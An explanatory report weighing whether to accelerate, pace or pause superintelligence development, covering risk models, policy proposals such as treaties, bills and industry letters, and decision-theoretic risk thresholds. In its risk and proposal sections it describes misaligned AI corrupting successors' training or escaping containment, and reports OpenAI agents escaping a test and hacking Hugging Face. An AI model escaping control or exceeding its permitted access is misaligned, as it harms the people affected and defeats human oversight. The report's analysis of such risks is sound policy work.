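# Whether to accelerate or pause the development of superintelligence when progress is monitored and the risks are uncertain

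## What is being decided, and what is at stake on each side?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. No company has released such a system, but AI is advancing quickly. Governments, developers and voters have to decide how fast the work should go before they know how near superintelligence is or how dangerous it would be. They can get some evidence on both points by monitoring, which means tracking tests, incidents and measures of research progress. Monitoring is imperfect, so they may have to change course later.

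Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how capable a system must be. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher threshold. The system would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that is superhuman only at Go or at predicting protein structures meets neither definition.

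Besides carrying on at the default speed, a society has four options:

- Accelerate: go faster than the default, for instance with public money or lighter regulation.
- Pace: slow progress without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).
- Pause: stop for a limited time or until some condition holds. The condition might be broad scientific agreement that development can go ahead safely.
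- Halt: stop with no planned restart.

A society can also apply different options to different activities. For example, it could pause the training of more capable models while letting hospitals use the ones they already have.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude, the company's model, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (Euronews, 2026) reports that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. Claude's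 ability does not meet the definitions above, because it is not general. That same week the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its capability index.

How long such gaps last may depend on how much AI research AI can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Anthropic's systems completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues consider one possible, based on preliminary and partly mixed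 evidence, but a shortage of computing power for experiments or the months that a long training run takes could prevent it. OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern, and its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

AI progress is also becoming harder to measure. METR, which tests how long a task AI can handle, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That is near the top of what METR's tests can measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

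Not everyone building these systems wants to go faster. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist recalls realising in 2023 that people would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves within his lifetime. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its own research the same weekend that Pachocki published his piece and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

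### What superintelligence could bring

The hoped-for gains from superintelligence are large. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, enough wealth to give everyone the lifestyle of a present-day billionaire, and much better tools for cooperation and government. They argue that AI could bring these gains by greatly increasing the amount of research. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while they estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends lasted until it matched the human total. If each started at one unit, the total would rise from 2 units to about 26 in a year. They conclude that a century of technological progress in under ten years is likely.

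That conclusion assumes research effort turns into working technology without much delay. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This exception matters because cures are the most urgent of the promised benefits.

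Much of the gain from faster development is that its benefits arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades benefits that AI would eventually help to deliver anyway. A five-year pause would therefore delay those benefits by roughly five years, and people who die in the meantime would miss them entirely. Later generations would lose much less if development restarts, but a permanent halt would deprive everyone of the benefits.

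Superintelligence might also protect people against other dangers. Synthetic biology could one day let anyone cause a catastrophe, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers building superintelligence first for that reason. The main objection is that a faster schedule leaves less time for alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, avoids part of this conflict. A pause would not be perfectly safe either, because some risky technology already exists. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that further development can lower the danger from it, both through technical fixes and because richer societies will pay more for safety.

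### What could go wrong

The first danger is loss of control to AI. As people do less of the research themselves, they have fewer chances to spot faults and lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape the computers that contain it. Estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent.

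AI that obeys perfectly brings a different danger, which is that the people who control it could stop needing everyone else. Owners of capital have always depended on workers, and a country's wealth and military strength have depended on its population. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that capable AI and robots would break this dependence. An elite that no longer needed the public would have reason to undo public education and no reason to support a basic income, and in the worst case it might see no reason for the masses to exist. Carvalho's closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. It is still relevant because it needs only human-level AI, so stopping short of superintelligence would not rule it out, and because success in alignment could make it worse by giving the elite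 AI that obeys more reliably.

War could come earlier still, since the expectation of superintelligence may be enough to start one. If a modest lead in AI can become a decisive military one, rivals have a motive to strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI capability is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, leaving it without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would frustrate even superintelligence. Even if he is right, governments that fear losing their deterrent could still rush to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also think AI could help peace by easing scarcity and monitoring arms control agreements.

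### A new world order, and why permanence matters

A "new world order", in the sense relevant to this choice, is a shift of power to AI systems, or to a small group that controls them, that people could not reverse. It could happen without anyone being killed. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways it might come about. A state with a decisive advantage could place itself above all other governments, ending the present system in which no government holds that position. A superintelligence that escaped human control might take that position instead. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "world in chains", a permanent tyranny under which humanity survives without a future of its own.

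Some definitions of catastrophe exclude a future in which people live comfortably under rulers they can never remove. In the earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, for example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) count only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. One author's low probability of "catastrophe" may therefore not include the danger that worries another.

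Power has changed hands many times, and novelty alone is a poor reason for alarm. Industrialisation destroyed old ways of life and brought threats of revolution, but people had time to respond, and the advanced economies built welfare states. Expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, shows how much that time matters. Suppose a regime that would reduce society's welfare by one unit a year has a 5 percent chance of arising. The expected loss is 1 unit if people can remove the regime after 20 years and 50 units if it lasts 1,000 years, although it is equally new in both cases.

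Researchers who fear loss of control think that once somebody activates a misaligned superintelligence, nobody can ever regain control of it or change its goals (*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Faster development makes such errors more likely, because decisions that are hard to reverse come in quicker succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century running ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours.

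Restraint also causes permanent losses. People who die during a pause do not get the cures that come after it, and a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might keep its powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but argues that the current course opens more.

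### Tools for weighing the two sides

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). The total is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk counts only if the earlier months passed safely. Over ten years the same hazard gives about 70 percent. A society can survive in the long run only if its hazard of destruction falls towards zero fast enough, because a constant hazard would eventually destroy it.

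Danger can build up over time or come with a particular advance. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk grows with the time people spend in a situation. If the chance of an asteroid strike were 0.1 percent a year, for example, the risk over ten years would be about 1 percent. Step risk comes from the advance itself, however fast people make it. If switching on superintelligence carried a 5 percent risk, delay alone would not change that. In these examples, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of state risk, so it would reduce total risk only if safety research in that time brought the step risk below about 4 percent.

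Much of the disagreement about speed is about which kind of danger dominates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and more advanced technology will eventually be safe, then moving faster shortens the dangerous period and lowers the total risk. Their result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together, and they give a counterexample where it does not. In it, technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)ᵏ, where t is time and k is higher when technology advances faster, while safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)² on a fixed schedule. With k = 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e⁻², about 14 percent. With k = 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. Accelerating technology without also accelerating safety policy can therefore make catastrophe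 certain when it was previously avoidable.

An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to change an opinion when evidence arrives. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the prior probability that a system is dangerous is 10 percent, the odds are 1 to 9. A warning sign three times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one raises the odds to 3 to 9, a posterior of 25 percent. An alarming sign that is equally probable from both would leave the probability at 10 percent.

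Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a project has even chances of gaining 100 or losing 60. Starting now has an expected value of 20. If waiting would reveal which case is true, a society could go ahead only in the good one, for an expected value of 50. The option is worth 30, so waiting is better if the delay loses less than that. The option is worth nothing if waiting reveals nothing, or if the chance to go ahead disappears in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a formal model of how fast to scale up a technology of unknown danger, separates this gain from the benefit of having more time to make the technology safer. Either can justify a slower pace without the other. A society might learn nothing new about the danger and still use the years to build defences, or it might learn that the danger was always small and that it could have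 moved sooner.

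## What have people proposed?

Since 2023, researchers, company employees and politicians have proposed many ways to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI. The United States government rejects most of them and wants development to continue quickly. The proposals differ in what they restrict, what would trigger and end the restriction, who would check compliance, and whether the terms would change with new evidence. This last difference matters because monitoring is useful only if its findings can change the plan.

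### Early calls to stop

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who started the AI company xAI that year. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

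Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the labs would not have known what to do with the extra months. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the option value of waiting is now high because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

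The institute published another letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The first signatories included five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Donald Trump. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

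The statement would not restrict today's AI. It would also let developers keep training more capable models without knowing which one would become superintelligent. It includes no test for either of its two conditions for lifting the ban, so someone would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus and how to measure public support.

### A draft treaty and a slower schedule

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like. The treaty would pause development, possibly for decades, and it includes a condition for restarting, although the researchers call it a halt. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that could later admit other countries.

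The treaty would mainly limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the legal maximum would be about a quarter of that. People could keep using existing models.

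The MIRI team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. A fixed limit would become less effective over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and its members could change the thresholds later.

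Inspectors would check the compute limit by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and specialised. A company that owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access at first, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring. The research ban would be harder to check, because a few researchers are easier to hide than a data centre. The MIRI team would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce it. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. The team concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and proposes reaching the treaty in stages.

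In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed letting development continue, but slowly enough for superintelligence to arrive in about 2040. The group's earlier scenario of rapid AI progress, *AI 2027*, had readers in government, including Vice President JD Vance. Under the new plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and companies in several countries would build more capable systems over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that companies should disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work without being able to copy their product.

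Under the treaty, safety researchers would work mainly with existing models and smaller new ones during the delay. The slower schedule would let them learn from more capable models, but each would carry some new risk. That schedule would also spread power across more companies and countries, whereas the treaty would leave the main decisions to two governments.

The AI Futures Project has also set out four options for pacing AI development within the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, favours two of them in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He is most interested in requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. He also likes a rule that would make developers devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, which would leave less for making their models more capable.

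A worrying test result makes a safety case harder to make, whereas the compute rule would apply equally to a harmless model and a dangerous one. The rule is easier to put into practice than safety cases, but Mowshowitz sees a problem in defining what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results, and that no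 company or country wants to slow down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a count from the first evening, when 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8 percent) had signed, as had 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter doesn't commit its signatories to a particular speed, so people with very different views could sign it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wants only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress that would still be much faster than today's. Another signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, thinks an indefinite ban might become necessary. Nate Soares of MIRI criticises the letter for understating the danger. He doubts that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help once AI was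 rapidly improving itself.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a pact among AI companies to delay new products could break it. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has proposed a consortium of AI companies with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Its members would share safety practices, pay for independent testing and follow an agreed procedure for coordinated delays. Hammond would address China only after the American companies had worked out how to coordinate among themselves.

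In his September 2026 essay, Amodei goes further than the letter he had signed and argues that companies should slow down now. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second is that in July, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

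Amodei would begin with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with the kind of access employees have and report on whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic immediately committed to having embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, he wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones to the extent that they can verify compliance.

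Two other AI leaders responded warmly, but neither committed to a particular speed. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing down.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, rules on the overall pace, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people setting the pace. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it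 came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. He also sees a conflict in Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that other companies copy its safety practices, because staying in the lead also pushes those companies to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

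### A ban in law, and a British compact

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In August, Sanders had asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, reminding them that their companies had promised to do so if their models became too dangerous to control.

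The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

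*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold for superintelligence than most researchers do. Its definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court might decide that a model already on sale matches people across many tasks, in which case the ban would also cover existing products.

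Under the bill, the agency could use test results to write and revise its rules for advanced AI, but the permanent ban on superintelligence would remain unless Congress repealed it, even if superintelligence were proven safe. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported when the bill was announced that its level of support was unclear.

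Britain is seeking an international agreement that more governments might accept. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree that people must always stay in control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will pursue this "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the reporting of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. These do not include a limit on how fast companies may train more capable models, but reporting and independent checks could give governments the evidence they would need to agree on one.

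### The case for going faster

Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees leadership in AI as a central part of the contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026) also reports that he does not want to give up America's edge. Trump thinks AI could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and has promised not to "stifle" it.

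Other officials make a broader case for speed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, describes AI as a chance to make bold choices that improve people's lives, and says the future is "something to be built, not awaited" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (White House, 2026) reports that the US delegation he led also rejected global governance of AI and offered allies "sovereign" AI technologies. On this view, each country should decide for itself how to use AI instead of following an international body.

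David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, believes fears about the technology are "becoming a panic". He holds developers responsible for making their products safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants companies to slow down voluntarily, without asking for anything in return, and that he prefers product liability to a system of government approval. Under product liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes but needs no permission to sell it. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

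Liability is a serious alternative because it lets companies with harmless products move quickly and makes careless ones pay for the harm they cause. Regulators also don't have to predict which systems are dangerous. Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company worth $1 trillion could not pay for $10 trillion of damage, and after a catastrophe there might be no courts to make it pay anything. Amodei therefore wants to keep liability and add regulation.

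The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord also mentions possible future laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, and Amodei called it only a start. "Super Intelligence" in the accord's name may refer to AI in general, because Trump the same day ordered federal agencies to use that term wherever they had written "AI". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that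 Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat beside Trump at the signing and said that trust and innovation do not conflict. According to Parekh, Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Some supporters of pacing accept part of the case for speed. One OpenAI employee signed the letter but promised to fight any pause prolonged forever by "endless unachievable gates". Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

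Some commentators who oppose the letter told Mowshowitz that the tools it asks for could lead to international tyranny, since anyone able to slow AI everywhere would hold great power over everyone. Hammond answers that free societies began when people accepted a common authority to stop them from killing one another, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could also concentrate power. His answer supports having some authority but leaves open how to stop it from abusing its power.

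The two camps may want progress at more similar speeds than their slogans suggest. Mowshowitz thinks that most opponents of pacing expect fast but manageable progress, while most signatories expect automated research to make it explosive. Hammond, for example, expects that full automation could produce a leap in capability that now takes three to six months in 24 hours or less. Someone who thinks this is impossible will see little reason to develop ways to slow down. Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research could therefore change more minds on both sides than further argument about values.

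Much of the official policy would keep AI development at its default speed rather than accelerate it. Declining to regulate avoids a possible obstacle, and promoting exports spreads systems that already exist. Many supporters of pacing also want wider use of current AI in medicine and science. The main dispute is over training more capable models and using AI to automate the research that produces them.

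China is the Trump administration's most concrete reason for refusing to slow down. The MIRI team estimates in its treaty that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which supports part of this argument. The team proposes bringing China into the agreement. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), which makes it harder to remove the obstacle he gives as his reason for going fast.

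China is pursuing its own AI governance, and Garekar thinks significant global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. Still, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each country learn of danger sooner, but it would not oblige either to slow down.

### Which proposals depend on monitoring

| Proposal | What it restricts | What triggers it | Who checks | What ends it | Response to new evidence |
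|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate agreement, or a government moratorium | No named body | Time, after at least six months | None required |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Immediate prohibition | No named body | Scientific consensus and public support | Evidence of safety could lift the ban |
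| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | The treaty taking effect | Inspectors and member states | Ability to build superintelligence safely | Members could change the limits |
| AI Futures Project plan, 2026 | Speed of progress towards superintelligence | An international deal | Governments and outside groups | Arrival of superintelligence, around 2040 | Safety cases would respond; a fixed compute share would not |
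| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 | Nothing yet | A later decision to slow down | Tools still to be built | Not specified | Evidence would inform that decision |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Speed of capability gains | Company commitments, then laws and agreements | Embedded evaluators | No fixed date | Speed would depend on whether safety keeps up |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Superintelligence, and advanced AI temporarily | The bill becoming law | A new federal agency | Agency rules end the pause; only repeal ends the ban | The rules could change; the ban would not |
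| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | No limit on speed proposed | An international agreement | Independent checkers | Not specified | Countries would disclose risks and incidents |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No limit on speed | Voluntary signature | Companies, boards and outside evaluators | Not specified | Laws could follow |

The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is unconditional, because no test result would lift it. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for its pause in advance, so good news could not have shortened the pause. A government that refused to slow down under any circumstances would also be making an unconditional commitment. Trump's position comes close to that, although the accord leaves room for later laws.

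The other proposals give monitoring a larger role, but they differ in what should happen by default, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. The Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI treaty would stop development until evidence showed that it was safe. The employees' letter would let development continue until people decided that a slowdown was necessary. Amodei would slow it now and let evaluators help decide when to proceed.

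Suppose developers want to build 100 systems, 10 of which are dangerous, and tests give a clear and correct answer for half of the dangerous systems and half of the safe ones. If society goes ahead unless a test shows danger, it will build 5 dangerous systems. If it waits until a test shows safety, it will build no dangerous ones but hold back 45 safe ones. Waiting is the better rule if building one dangerous system does more than nine times as much harm as holding back one safe system. Better tests would reduce both kinds of mistake.

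## How much risk would be acceptable if the choice were now or never?

In the simplest version of the choice, we build superintelligence immediately or never, with no chance to wait for safer methods or new evidence. Real decisions are more flexible, but this version shows how much danger the benefits alone could justify. Published estimates of the acceptable risk range from far below 1 percent to anything short of certain extinction, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the value of longer or richer lives.

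### A threshold based on life expectancy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether building superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive today. He assumes that without it they have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, new medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If superintelligence goes badly, he assumes that everyone dies at once.

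Let x be the probability that everyone dies. Building gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and not building gives 40. Building therefore raises life expectancy if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a risk of 90 percent, for example, remaining life expectancy would be 140 years, three and a half times what people have now. That average would combine a 90 percent chance of dying immediately with a 10 percent chance of living for many centuries.

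The general formula also includes the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Someone with a constant death rate m lives for 1/m years on average, so building is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life became twice as good as well as longer, the threshold would rise to 98.6 percent. If life became ten times as good, the threshold would be 99.7 percent. If a new world order halved everyone's quality of life but let them live for 1,400 years, the threshold would still be 94 percent, because the many extra years outweigh the loss of quality. The formula gives no separate weight to whether people control their own future.

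The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. Bostrom says he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. He also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent, and it rises to 67 percent if those 60 years are twice as good. These lower thresholds are more relevant for anyone who doubts that superintelligence would stop ageing.

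Some readers took the model to mean that a 97 percent risk of extinction is acceptable. Bostrom replied that it shows only that, if its assumptions hold, building superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. The model leaves out how the gains and losses are shared, and it counts only people alive now. Bostrom also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

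He mainly argues against comparing the building of superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but people who refuse superintelligence will still die of age and disease, as about 170,000 do every day. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. This is a good reason to count the deaths from forgoing superintelligence as well as those from building it, but it does not settle how much an extra century of life is worth.

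### When later years count for less

The 97 percent threshold depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life lived next year. Many economists instead apply a discount rate, which makes benefits count for less the later they come. At 3 percent a year, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today.

Discounting greatly lowers the threshold. With a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 years are worth about 33, so the threshold is only 44 percent. Living forever would raise it to just 45 percent. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* fit this calculation, since they show that if safety never improves, launching is worthwhile at a 20 percent risk but not at 50 percent.

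People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Drawing on studies in health economics, he makes utility, a number for how good an outcome is, proportional to years of life raised to the power 0.74. Doubling someone's remaining life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the highest acceptable risk of death in exchange for doubling it falls from 50 to 40 percent.

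This adjustment matters less when the potential gain is very large. Without discounting, it lowers the threshold for a 1,400-year life only from 97 to 93 percent. With 3 percent discounting and a life twice as good, the threshold is about 61 percent.

### Growth against extinction

Longer life is only one of the possible benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones first models how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill them all.

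Jones assumes that while the AI runs, consumption (the goods and services each person uses) grows by 10 percent a year and humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. After T years, consumption is e^(0.1T) times its starting level and the probability of survival is e^(−0.01T). To keep the mathematics simple, he also assumes that all the growth and danger arrive immediately and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. He says he made up the extinction risk. The growth rate is deliberately high, compared with an average of about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years.

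Running the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

(yearly extinction risk) × v ≤ (yearly growth),

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. At a risk of 1 percent, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and brings 10 percent growth, so society should start. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent, and society should not run the AI at all.

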